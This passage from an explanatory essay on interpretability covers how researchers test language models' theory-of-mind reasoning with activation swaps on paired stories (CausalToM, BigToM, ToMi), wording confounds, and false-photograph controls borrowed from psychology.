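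ToMi's lack of variety is harder to fix. Sclar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on ToMi until it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. The model scored 32% on stories that used the same types of sentence but moved the object several times between four containers. A subspace trained on ToMi pairs could be too specific to ToMi's plots in the same way. Testing it on BigToM without retraining would be a good check, since the two datasets share almost no phrasing.

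ExploreToM, a later generator, searches possible plots for ones that models get wrong. Its stories are much more varied than ToMi's. *Explore Theory of Mind* reports accuracies as low as 0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9% for GPT-4o. ExploreToM is therefore a demanding test, but models would get too many of its stories wrong for it to be a good source of pairs.

BigToM's stories read more naturally and include actions and desires, so they are better for checking whether a result from simpler stories holds more widely. Prakash and colleagues used them this way with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, running swaps that included one meant to change the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". They did their main experiments on CausalToM because they judged that BigToM lacks the consistent structure that causal analysis needs.

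## CausalToM: stories made for activation swapping

Prakash and colleagues wrote CausalToM because they needed stories that researchers can edit in many ways and that models can reliably answer questions about. BigToM's stories were too tightly plotted to edit freely. One involves a flood and a gate that releases the water, and if the gate stays closed, the rest of the story stops making sense. CausalToM's stories have almost no plot, so most edits leave them coherent.

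### Two people, two containers and "unknown"

In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. First "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer". Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

Prakash and colleagues fill four templates from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, which is enough for more than two billion stories per template. Each experiment uses 80 randomly sampled pairs. One template leaves out who can see whom. The other three state it, for example with "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Two characters and two containers give four possible questions:

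| What does ... contain? | No mention of who sees whom | Bob can observe Carla, but she can't observe him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob believe the bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob believe the cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla believe the bottle | unknown | unknown |
| Carla believe the cup | coffee | coffee |

Instructions placed before the story tell the model that characters form beliefs only from their own actions and from actions they can observe, and that it should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container. These instructions matter most for the template that doesn't mention who sees whom. Two people working in the same restaurant might well see each other, so "unknown" is right only if the reader assumes they don't. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave the intended answer more than 95% of the time, and the researchers dropped the stories it got wrong.

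Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Each character fills a container once and nobody replaces the contents, so Bob is either right about the cup or has no belief about it. "Unknown" still separates belief from fact to some extent, because the cup holds coffee whether or not Bob knows. But the stories test whether a model keeps track of who knows what, and a model could do that and still fail the Sally test. (The false beliefs in this work come from a smaller set of swaps on BigToM.)

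### A hypothesis about labels

The pairs make more sense with the hypothesis in view. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels the things in the story by their order and looks up the answer at the end:

1. The first character, container and content (Bob, the bottle and beer) get the label 1. The second ones (Carla, the cup and coffee) get the label 2.
2. The vector at the word "coffee" stores Carla's label and the cup's label, alongside coffee's own label.
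3. The question names Carla and the cup, and their labels move to the final token.
4. Attention from the final token finds the content stored with those two labels, and brings back that content's own label, 2.
5. The final token uses this 2 to find the word "coffee", and brings back the word itself.

Steps 4 and 5 are both what the researchers call a lookback, in which the model keeps two copies of the same label. One copy, the address, is next to information that may be needed later (the payload). The other, the pointer, is at the later token that needs this information. Attention scores how well a vector at the later token matches vectors at earlier ones, so the pointer matches the address strongly and attention copies the payload to the later token.

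This makes sense when the question comes after the story. Nothing in the story shows whether the question will be about Bob or Carla, so the model stores labels with each drink and later retrieves only what the question requires.

The hypothesis gives a definite answer to every question:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{content 1} & \text{if (character, container)} = (1, 1) \\ \text{content 2} & \text{if (character, container)} = (2, 2) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

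If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the labels are (2, 1), which match neither drink. The equation covers stories in which no character can see another. An extra step is needed when one can.

Unlike the equations for Noor, this causal model has no variable for a belief. Its variables are labels and words, and the swaps test how the language model finds the answer to a question about a belief.

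### Replacing one word

The simplest pairs differ in one word of the story. In one pair, David fills the bottle in the base story and Bob fills it in the source story. Copying activations for Bob changes the answer from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues also made pairs that differ only in the container (a mug instead of the bottle) or only in the content (milk instead of beer).

Repeating the swap at each layer and token gave a rough map of where the information goes. Information about the drink stays at the word for the drink until the later layers, then goes directly to the final token. Information about the character and the container reaches the final token earlier and is later replaced there by information about the drink.

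The map doesn't show what the information is, since the vector copied for Bob could hold his name, his label or his connection to the beer.

### The same words in a different order

Another pair has the same people, containers and drinks in both stories, but exchanges the two sentences:

| | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with coffee |
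| Second | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with beer |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |

Prakash and colleagues replace the vector at "beer" in the base story with the vector at "beer" in the source story, and do the same for "coffee". This swaps the two words' labels without moving the words. "Beer" now has the labels for the second character and second container, which in the base story are Carla and the cup. Under the hypothesis, the model should therefore answer "beer", although it answered "coffee" in both runs.

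The model gave this answer most reliably when the swap was at layers 33 to 38 of its 80. In much earlier layers, the vector at "beer" mainly represents the word, which is the same in both stories, so copying it changes little.

The characters hold the same beliefs in both stories. Carla thinks the cup holds coffee, and Bob thinks the bottle holds beer. If the copied vectors had carried a complete belief such as "Carla thinks the cup holds coffee", copying them would not have changed the answer. The pair is therefore a useful control for testing a claimed subspace for Carla's belief, since swapping that subspace between these stories should have no effect.

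### "Beer", "coffee" and "tea"

The most informative pair exchanges the order and also changes the drinks:

| | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with water |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | tea |

This time, Prakash and colleagues copy the vector at the final token, just before the model answers. If that vector holds a pointer, it points to drink 1, because Carla comes first in the source story. Drink 1 in the base story is beer, so the model should say "beer". If the vector already holds the answer, the model should say "tea".

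Both predictions were right, at different layers. Copying at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer" on nearly all of the 80 pairs, and copying after layer 56 changed it to "tea". So the model seems to hold a pointer at the final token until about layer 52 and replace it with the word itself by layer 56.

"Beer" is strong evidence because neither run would give that answer. The source story doesn't mention beer, so the copied vector can't have contained the word and must have contained something that leads the later layers to the beer in the base story. But the base story has only two drinks, so we would also expect "beer" from a swap that just made the model reject "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism when they repeated these experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three containers and three contents, where rejecting one drink still leaves two.

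"Tea" is weaker evidence, since a copied belief with the value "tea" would give the same answer as a copied word.

The pair needs both changes. The table gives the predicted answers for source stories with one change or both, worked out from the hypothesis:

| Source story | Its own answer | After copying the pointer | After copying the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, new drinks | tea | coffee | tea |
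| Exchanged order, same drinks | coffee | beer | coffee |
| Exchanged order, new drinks | tea | beer | tea |

The base story's answer is "coffee". Because both the drinks and the order change, one swap can reveal either variable. If only the drinks changed, copying the pointer would have no visible effect, and a researcher might conclude that layers 34 to 52 hold nothing relevant. Copying the word would likewise have no visible effect if only the order changed.

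Copying only a small part of the 8,192-dimensional vector also produced these results. A subspace of 20 dimensions was enough for the pointer, and one of 33 was enough for the word. The exact sizes probably mean little, since Prakash and colleagues reported subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions for this experiment in their May 2025 preprint.

Whole-vector swaps gave the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. CausalToM's stories never have more than three items of each kind. Results could differ for longer stories, since position mattered much less in the middle of the long lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested.

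### Holding part of the story fixed

The same two stories can also test whether the labels really exist in two copies. Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors at the characters and containers from the source story, which gives Carla and the cup the label 1 instead of 2. They did this in two ways:

- **Everything later recomputes.** The vector at "coffee" now stores the label 1 for Carla and the cup, and so does the final token. The labels still match, so the answer should stay "coffee".
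- **The vectors at the two drinks keep their original values.** The final token now looks for the label 1, but the vector at "coffee" still stores 2. The match is with "beer", so that should be the answer.

Swaps at layers 20 to 34 changed the answer to "beer", but only when the drinks' vectors kept their original values. This follows directly if the model uses two copies that have to match, and is hard to explain if it simply passes "coffee" along from Carla to the question.

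### Four possible answers from one pair

Some pairs start from "unknown", which leaves room for even more distinct predictions:

| | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| First | Carla fills the cup with tea | Bob fills the bottle with beer |
| Second | Bob fills the bottle with water | Carla fills the cup with coffee |
| Question about Carla | What does she believe the bottle contains? | What does she believe the cup contains? |
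| Answer | unknown | coffee |

In the base story, the question is labeled (1, 2), for the first character and the second container. Prakash and colleagues change only one label at a time. If Carla's label comes from the source story, the question becomes (2, 2) and the answer should be "water". If the bottle's label comes from the source story, the question becomes (1, 1) and the answer should be "tea". If the swap copied the source story's answer, the model would answer "coffee", and if it had no effect, the answer would stay "unknown".

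The answers changed as predicted. After the first of these swaps, the model answered as if Carla had filled the bottle, although the text still named Bob. The swap changed which character the question referred to, but not what Carla did or saw. A changed answer to a belief question therefore isn't enough to show that the swap changed a belief.

### Switching one character's view on or off

The pairs closest to the Noor story change whether one character can observe the other:

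| | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| First | Carla fills the cup with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second | Bob fills the bottle with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with water |
| Can Carla observe Bob's actions? | no | yes |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | water |

Bob can't observe Carla in either story. If a swap copies only the fact that Carla can observe Bob, she should learn what he did in the base story, so the predicted answer is "coffee". Again, neither run gives that answer without the swap. If the drinks were the same in both stories, the source story's answer would also be "coffee", and we couldn't tell whether the swap had copied what Carla can see or just the word.

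This wording comes from the preprint by Prakash and colleagues. In their ICLR 2026 poster, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues change the people and containers too. Karen and Max fill a flute and a jar in the base story, while Carla and Bob fill a cup and a bottle in the source story. Any names or containers that a swap carried over would therefore refer to nothing in the base story.

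In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the layers at which the swap worked depended on which tokens Prakash and colleagues copied:

| Copied tokens | Layers at which the answer became "coffee" |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 on |

Neither swap worked alone between layers 24 and 31. The researchers explain this with a third kind of lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about observing, leaves one copy there and sends another to the words that follow. In these layers, both copies exist and have to match. Replacing only one breaks the match, while replacing both preserves it.

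The gap is good evidence that information passes from these sentences to the question at roughly these layers, but weaker evidence for a lookback in particular. If the model instead moved the information directly, a little at each layer, copying either set of tokens alone midway might transfer too little to change the answer, while copying both would still change it.

It is also unclear what the lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second sentence about observing to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. The swap had less effect when they blocked attention to either the sentence in which the observed character acts or the other sentence about observing. They speculate that the model retrieves the observed character's label and then uses it to find the drink.

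A simpler possibility is that the model marks Carla as knowing everything in the story. With only two characters, the answers are the same whether Carla sees the other character's actions or knows everything. A third character whom Carla can't observe would distinguish the two possibilities, but none of the three models the researchers tested could consistently answer questions about who sees whom in stories with three characters.

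### Which pairs change a mental state

Most of these pairs are not minimal pairs for a belief:

| Difference between the stories | Whose beliefs differ | Is the predicted answer new to both runs? |
|---|---|---|
| David or Bob fills the bottle | one person replaces another | no |
| Order of the sentences | nobody's | yes |
| Order and drinks | both characters' | yes for the pointer, no for the word |
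| Carla's view of Bob, and the drinks | both characters' | yes |
| Carla's view of Bob only | Carla's | no |

The last row is easy to write from the templates by changing "cannot" to "can" in one sentence, though it isn't one of the published experiments. It is the only row where exactly one character's belief differs, and its predicted answer is the same as the source story's.

The wider pairs still give precise predictions because the hypothesis specifies what each variable does in the base story, however different the source story is. The extra differences can even help reveal when a swap copies the wrong information. In the pair about Carla's view, a swap that accidentally copied the drink would give "water" instead of the predicted "coffee".

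But a wide pair can't show that an edit changed only one mental state. If the sentence "Carla can observe Bob's actions" also made her seem more attentive or more senior, both pairs would include that difference, but placebo questions would easily reveal it only in the minimal pair. It seems best to check the edit on the minimal pair and then run the swap on the wide one.

CausalToM has no pairs for desire. Its characters fill containers "to complete an order", but the stories don't say what anyone ordered or wants.

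### CoSToM: one dialogue and two copies of a model

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, do ask about desires, along with beliefs and intentions, in dialogues where two people negotiate over food, water and firewood or one tries to persuade the other. They call their method causal tracing, which usually means comparing a run on a clean input with a run on a corrupted one, but they use no corrupted input or second dialogue.

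Instead, Li and colleagues use two copies of the same model. One copy processes the dialogue. They take its activations at one layer and insert them into the other copy, which receives only a question, such as how much each person wants the firewood. They then compare the second copy's answer with the dataset's label. Since the second copy isn't given the dialogue, a right answer normally has to come from the inserted activations or a lucky guess.

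With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on one negotiator's desires was 37.4% using activations from layer 0, 40.8% from layer 2 and 2.4% from layer 24. Accuracy on the negotiations declined in a broadly similar way for other mental states and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain most of the information about mental states.

The result at layer 0 suggests that the second copy may instead be recovering the words of the dialogue from the activations and working out the desire itself. At layer 0 the model has barely processed the dialogue, so the activations mostly represent individual words. Accuracy would then be highest at the start and fall as the activations became harder for the second copy to use, which is roughly what happened.

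A paired dialogue would help decide between the two explanations. A negotiator could want firewood most in one version and water most in the other, with everything else the same. Researchers would take activations from tokens after the negotiator states the preference, copy them into a run on the other version, and predict which offer the negotiator accepts. If the early layers represent only words, copying these activations at layer 2 should have little effect.

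## Wording differences that imitate a belief difference

The two stories in a pair must differ in some of their words, or the model would process them identically. But if the same words always accompany the same belief, a subspace trained on the pairs may represent something about the words rather than the belief.

The false-belief version of Noor's story contains "not" and the true-belief version doesn't, so copying activations from one to the other may transfer the negation rather than the belief. Other features predict the answer even though they are the same in both stories. In BigToM, the false-belief answer is always the object's earlier state, so the training may find "the first milk mentioned" instead of "the milk Noor believes is there".

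| Feature | Example from the Noor story | What a model could track instead of her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Length and token position | "sees" is one word, "does not see" is three | how long the story is |
| Negation | only the false-belief version has "not" | whether there is a "not" |
| First mention | oat milk comes first | the first milk |
| Last mention | almond milk comes last | the most recent milk |
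| Number of mentions | "oat milk" three times, "almond milk" once | the more frequent milk |
| Mental verb | "Noor knows" in one story, "Noor thinks" in the other | whether the verb implies that she is right |

### Stories of unequal length

The simplest way to copy activations is by position, so that the vector at the source story's 40th token replaces the one at the base story's 40th token. This only makes sense if the two tokens play the same role. In the Noor pair, they stop doing so right after her name (counting each word as one token):

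| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source story | Noor | sees | her | coworker | swapping | the | milk | | |
| Base story | Noor | does | not | see | her | coworker | swapping | the | milk |

Copying position 7 would put the vector for "milk" where the base story has "swapping". Every later token, including the whole question, is also off by two positions. The jumbled sentence could be the reason if the answer changes, and if it doesn't, the belief may have ended up at a token where the later layers don't use it.

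The best solution is an edit that keeps the number of tokens the same. The ToMi pair that only reorders two sentences does this, as does swapping "can" and "cannot" in CausalToM if each word is a single token. Researchers should check the token counts with the tokenizer of the model they are testing, because tokenizers split words differently.

If the lengths have to differ, researchers can align the stories by role instead. They can copy the vector at "milk" in one story to "milk" in the other, or the vector at the last token of each sentence to the last token of its counterpart. The end of a sentence is a reasonable choice because its vector can draw on everything before it, but copying only there may miss information that stays at individual words. In CausalToM, for example, it would miss the information about the drink, which stays at the drink's own word until the later layers. If both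 stories end with the same question, researchers can align its tokens by counting backward from the final one.

Alignment ensures that the right vectors replace each other, but the stories still differ in length. A subspace trained on many such pairs could distinguish the two versions by their length or by the word "not".

### Separating "not" from not seeing

Negation is easy to separate from belief, because a story can describe either situation with or without it:

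| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Noor watches while her coworker swaps the milk. | Noor does not look away while her coworker swaps the milk. |
| Noor misses the swap | Noor looks away while her coworker swaps the milk. | Noor does not watch while her coworker swaps the milk. |

Swapping activations between the two sentences that contain "not" should change the answer about the character's belief. Swapping them between the two sentences in which she sees the event should not change it. If the second swap does change the answer, the copied activations may carry the negation.

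### Sixteen versions of each story

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, balanced several features of the wording at once. They used 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object in a starting place and another character moves it. Each scenario has 16 versions, one for every combination of four choices:

- The first character sees the move or doesn't.
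- The last sentence is about a belief ("John thinks the book is in the") or a search ("John looks for the book in the").
- The starting place or the new place comes first in the text.
- The starting place or the new place comes last.

Each passage mentions both places exactly twice. In one, David stores wine in the garage and grabs a drink from the fridge, and Marta later moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. David's drink doesn't matter to the plot, but it gives the fridge its second mention.

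Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that 41 open models gave to the two places as the next word. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Whether the character saw the move had a statistically reliable effect in 14 of the models, always in the right direction. A 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was the most accurate, at 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 613 people who each completed a single passage, about 82.7% were right.

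Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In a separate test of seven larger models, all seven were sensitive to what the character saw. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 73.4%, although it answers more than 95% of CausalToM's questions as intended. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone. For example, CausalToM's instructions explain how characters form beliefs. Still, a researcher who balances the wording this thoroughly should expect to drop more pairs because the model gets one of the stories wrong.

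### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Both people and models were also more likely to name the starting place when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for". The starting place is the right answer only when the character has a false belief, so "thinks" makes false-belief versions easier and true-belief versions harder.

In people, the effect was fairly large. In the statistical model that Trott and colleagues fitted, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the starting place by about 2.8. If people were evenly split after "looks for", about 73% would name the starting place after "thinks".

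The verb's effect on people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. But what the character saw had a much larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. Researchers want to measure this second effect, and relative to it, the verb matters more for models than for people.

Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that the belief is false, because a speaker who considered it true could have said "knows". Another possible reason is that "looks for" describes the next event in the story, and people in stories often find what they are looking for.

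If a pair changes the verb, swapping activations may seem to transfer a belief when it has only transferred the verb's effect on the answer. Suppose Noor watches her coworker move the milk from the fridge to a cooler. The base run ends with "Noor looks for the milk in the" and the source run with "Noor thinks the milk is in the". Noor believes the milk is in the cooler in both runs, but a model strongly influenced by the verb might answer "cooler" in the base run and "fridge" in the source run. Copying activations from the end of the source run into the base run could then change the base answer to "fridge", as if Noor had missed the move.

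The same problem arises if the verb is in the story itself. A reader can tell which belief is true from the verbs in "Noor knows the pitcher holds almond milk" and "Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk", even without the rest of the plot. Using "thinks" in both is safer.

Researchers who ask about both belief and action after a swap must use two different sentences. They should compare each answer with the model's answer to the same sentence before the swap, not with its answer to the other sentence.

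### Order, copying and paraphrase

Steele and colleagues used similar checks in their experiments with colored cups. In the stories where a character sees only one of two painters, they randomized which painter acts first. They then calculated the order gap, the difference in accuracy between stories where the painter she sees acts last and stories where that painter acts first. The order gap is 1 for a model that always names the last color and should be near 0 for a model that tracks what she saw.

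A model with high average accuracy can still have a large order gap. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time but had an order gap of 0.28. If both orders were equally common, it was right nearly every time in one order and about 73% of the time in the other.

A model can also pass this check on one type of story and fail it on another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked what one character thinks another believes. It scored 88% on stories about an object's properties but 57% to 65% on stories about an object that someone had moved, where its order gap was 0.6 to 0.7.

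Another check is whether the text mentions both the believed color and the true one. If it mentions only one color, a model can answer correctly by copying it. On questions about one character's view of another's belief, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 when copying was enough, but only 0.28 when the text mentioned both colors. Guessing between the two would give 0.50, and the model did worse because it tended to name the true color. Items that simply assert one belief contain a single color, so they don't rule out copying.

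A model can also learn a copying rule from worked examples in the prompt, so Steele and colleagues wrote theirs with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items. With four such examples, the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B scored about 95% on questions that set a belief against a fact. The 3-billion-parameter model learned a strategy from the same examples that depended on clause order.

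They also tested whether the subspace that selects between belief and fact depends on a particular verb. The subspace trained on "believes" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", and the source text's color appeared in at most 1.4% of cases. This is good evidence that the subspace doesn't just detect the word "believes". But none of the three verbs implies that the belief is true, so the test doesn't show what would happen with "knows".

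### Added words that should not matter

Evening out two stories by adding neutral words to the shorter one seems harmless, but there is some evidence that it isn't. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained probes on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, using BigToM stories followed by a statement about the character's belief. Like Zhu and colleagues, they trained separate probes for the character's belief and for the facts. They then varied the prompt in four ways:

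| Change | In the Noor story | Probes for her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | ten meaningless tokens before the statement | generally less accurate |
| Unrelated statement | "The water valve is closed" after the statement | less accurate |
| Time | "In the end," before the statement | generally less accurate |
| Initial belief | a sentence in the story that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk | more accurate |

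The result for "In the end" was the most surprising, because Bortoletto and colleagues had expected the phrase to help by making clear which point in the story the statement was about. The drop for the unrelated statement is easier to explain, because the probes used the activations at the last token, which now belonged to a sentence about a valve.

The probes for the facts remained about 95% accurate or better throughout. So extra words seem to most disturb the part of the activations that depends on Noor's perspective, which is the part a swap is meant to copy. If only one story in a pair contains a phrase such as "in the end", the phrase could change the copied activations without changing what Noor believes.

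Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that their probes didn't rely on spurious patterns, partly because probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. As with the probes in *CARD*, that check can't rule out that the probes relied on wording.

Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove a confound that always goes in the same direction. In one experiment, researchers averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers and added the result to the model's activations. For Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy on true-belief versions from 84% to 97%. It raised accuracy by exactly the same amount on control stories in which the event changes nothing, so part of the benefit may have little to do with inferring a changed belief.

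### When one word changes the belief

Some edits cause the opposite problem, where a small change in wording should change the character's belief but the model's answer stays the same. In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind had emerged in large language models because they passed standard false-belief tests. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. One story involves a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The models still predicted that a character would believe the bag held chocolate when it was transparent or the character couldn't read.

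Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, wrote such alterations for a larger set of stories. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gave these results for stories about a moved object:

| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard false belief | 97.5% |
| Someone the character trusts reports the move | 83.3% |
| The question is about the other person | 68.8% |
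| The object is *on* something instead of *in* it | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% |

An older model, text-davinci-002, scored much higher on the last two, at 71.4% and 66.7%. Shapira and colleagues suggest that newer models may treat every detail as important because their training rewards cooperative answers. Models may also favor surprising continuations, since people rarely write down the obvious. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that when the character is right about what a container holds, models may succeed by naming whatever the text mentioned last.

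de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new alterations, because newer models might have seen the published ones in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without extended reasoning. The models did well on most of the alterations, and Claude did better with reasoning than without it. But all of them failed the "on" story and the story with transparent containers, apart from half credit for GPT-5 on the transparent containers.

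In the "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest. While he is at school, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. The expected answer is "suitcase", because Adu can see the flower when he comes back. Claude answered "chest" and called the story a classic false-belief task.

This is weaker evidence of a failure than it seems. There was only one story of each type, and de Haan and colleagues report no human answers for comparison. The story also ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment before he looks around.

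Other results they report suggest a more general bias. On a paraphrased version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, with 38.5% and 80.5%. If a model gives the false-belief answer to almost any story that resembles the Sally test, its answers to the two versions will often match. Before copying anything, researchers should therefore check that the model's answer changes when the belief does and stays the same when only the wording changes.

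### Counterbalancing one story

A short story can balance most of these features at once:

> Noor's café is just a kitchen and a garden. In the kitchen, Noor puts the milk in the fridge and the juice in the cooler. She then waits in the kitchen until just before her coworker moves the milk from the fridge to the cooler. Later, Noor wants the milk. Noor thinks the milk is in the

The story has six parts that can change independently:

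| Part | This version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Time | until just before | until just after |
| Where Noor waits | in the kitchen | in the garden |
| First mention | the milk in the fridge and the juice in the cooler | the juice in the cooler and the milk in the fridge |
| Last mention | from the fridge to the cooler | to the cooler from the fridge |
| Readout | Noor thinks the milk is in the | Noor looks for the milk in the |
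| Starting place | the fridge | the cooler (exchange the two words throughout) |

That makes $2^6 = 64$ versions. They all have the same number of words, mention each place twice and contain no negation. The starting place has to vary because milk is usually kept in a fridge, so a model could otherwise guess "fridge" without following the story.

The right answer depends on the time and the room together:

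| | Until just before the move | Until just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Noor waits in the kitchen | she misses it: starting place | she sees it: new place |
| Noor waits in the garden | she sees it: new place | she misses it: starting place |

Without the garden versions, a model could get everything right by linking "before" to the starting place and "after" to the new one. With both rooms, this rule is right for only 32 of the 64 versions. Always naming the fridge, the first place mentioned, the last place mentioned or the milk's real location is also right for only 32.

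For a minimal pair, researchers change either the time or the room and keep the other five parts the same. The base story is the version printed above, where the right answer is "fridge". The table gives the expected answer after swapping in activations from each of three source stories, depending on what those activations hold. These answers follow from the design and are not experimental results.

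| Source story | Noor's belief | "Before" or "after" | "Kitchen" or "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, after | cooler | cooler | fridge |
| Garden, before | cooler | fridge | cooler |
| Garden, after | fridge | cooler | cooler |

No single source story separates all three possibilities, but each possibility gives a different pattern of answers across the three source stories. Researchers could also train a subspace on pairs of kitchen stories, then copy it from garden stories into kitchen stories with the same starting place. Copying her belief would then always produce a different answer from copying "before" or "after".

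Even with balanced wording, the copied activations might hold the finished answer rather than Noor's belief, since both predict the same results in this table. They might also hold whether Noor was present for the move, because the time and the room together determine this. To separate these explanations, researchers still need source stories in which Noor's belief, what she perceived and the answer lead to different predictions.

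## Matched stories without a mind

Even when the wording is balanced, a false-belief story differs from a true-belief story in a way that doesn't depend on minds. If Noor misses the swap, her belief no longer matches what is in the pitcher, the way an old photograph or map can fail to match the world. A model might handle all three with one rule, such as "if the record is older than the change, answer with the old state". Copying that rule's result from one story to the other could change the answer about Noor just as copying her belief would.

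### The outdated photograph

Psychologists have a control for this, which Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Perner, Leekam and colleagues describe the task in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*. Someone photographs a person lying on a mat, and while the photo develops, a second person takes the first one's place. The child then has to say who will be on the mat in the picture.

In Zaitchik's experiments, 31% of three-year-olds and 61% of four-year-olds were right about the photograph, compared with 41% and 84% for a false belief. If young children fail the Sally test because they don't understand minds, they should have found the photograph easier.

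*People thinking about thinking people* (Saxe and Kanwisher, 2003) brought the control into brain imaging. Its first experiment compared stories about false beliefs with stories about hidden physical processes, such as a pot of water boiling dry overnight. Only the belief stories involved a false representation, so the second experiment added stories about photographs. In one, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops.

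Seven people took part in both experiments. The researchers used the first to find a region near the temporo-parietal junction, where two lobes of the brain meet, and measured its response in the second. The signal rose 1.6% above its resting level for false beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. The photograph questions took people slightly longer to answer, so the belief stories weren't simply harder. Since the region also responded to photographs, it seems to respond more strongly to beliefs, but not only to them. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, disputes that the region on the right side of the brain is specific to reasoning about minds.

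A photograph story also has no character who holds a belief, so Saxe and Kanwisher included descriptions of people's physical appearance. The region responded no more to these than to descriptions of objects, but it responded more to stories about what people wanted.

In *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011) tested 20 belief stories and 20 photograph or map stories on 62 adults to find out whether a few unusual stories produced the effect. The difference held across the set, but individual stories varied a lot. In the right-hand region, the weakest belief story, about a colorblind man's shirt, produced less activity than the strongest photograph story, about a car that someone repaints after a traffic camera photographs it. Swap experiments should also report results for each story.

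The stories also aren't matched for the number of people they mention, which tends to be higher in the belief stories. In one other region, the precuneus, the number of people in a story predicted activity better than whether the story was about a belief or a photograph.

### A belief and a photograph in nearly the same words

For a language model, researchers can match the two kinds of story much more closely:

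> Early in the morning, the milk is on the shelf. A coworker moves it to the table at eleven. Noor looks into the kitchen just once, at eight. According to Noor, the milk is on the

> Early in the morning, the milk is on the shelf. A coworker moves it to the table at eleven. A camera photographs the kitchen just once, at eight. According to the photo, the milk is on the

The right answer to both is "shelf". Changing "eight" to "twelve" makes it "table" in both. The camera has to be automatic, because if Noor took the picture herself, she would see the kitchen and form a belief about the milk.

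The belief story still has one more person in it than the photo story. Noor can want the milk and go to get it, but a photo can't, so the control works only for questions about content, not action. The shared question may also suit one story better than the other. Perner and colleagues asked some children "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?", to match "In the photo, what is on Peter's shirt?". Only 8% answered the question about Mary's head correctly, compared with 53% when the question was what she thinks.

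Perner and colleagues' more basic objection is that the photo is outdated but not false, because it correctly shows where the milk was at eight. Noor's belief is about where the milk is now, and it is wrong.

Their data suggest that the two tasks are difficult for different reasons, even though average scores are similar. Of 66 children who did both tasks, 21 passed both, 17 failed both and 28 passed only one, which is close to what we would expect if the tasks were unrelated. In another experiment, getting children to look at the back of the photo raised their accuracy from 35% to 67%, but getting them to look at the believer barely helped (28% to 33%).

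A misleading sign is a closer match than a photo because, like a belief, it can be wrong about the present. Perner and colleagues cite a study in which children's scores on misleading-sign tasks correlated strongly with their scores on false-belief tasks. For the milk story, the sign could be a note on the kitchen door that reads "The milk is on the shelf" and that nobody has updated. Both the photo and the note are worth using, because a result that holds only for the photo might reflect the difference between "outdated" and "false".

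### What Qwen does with beliefs and photographs

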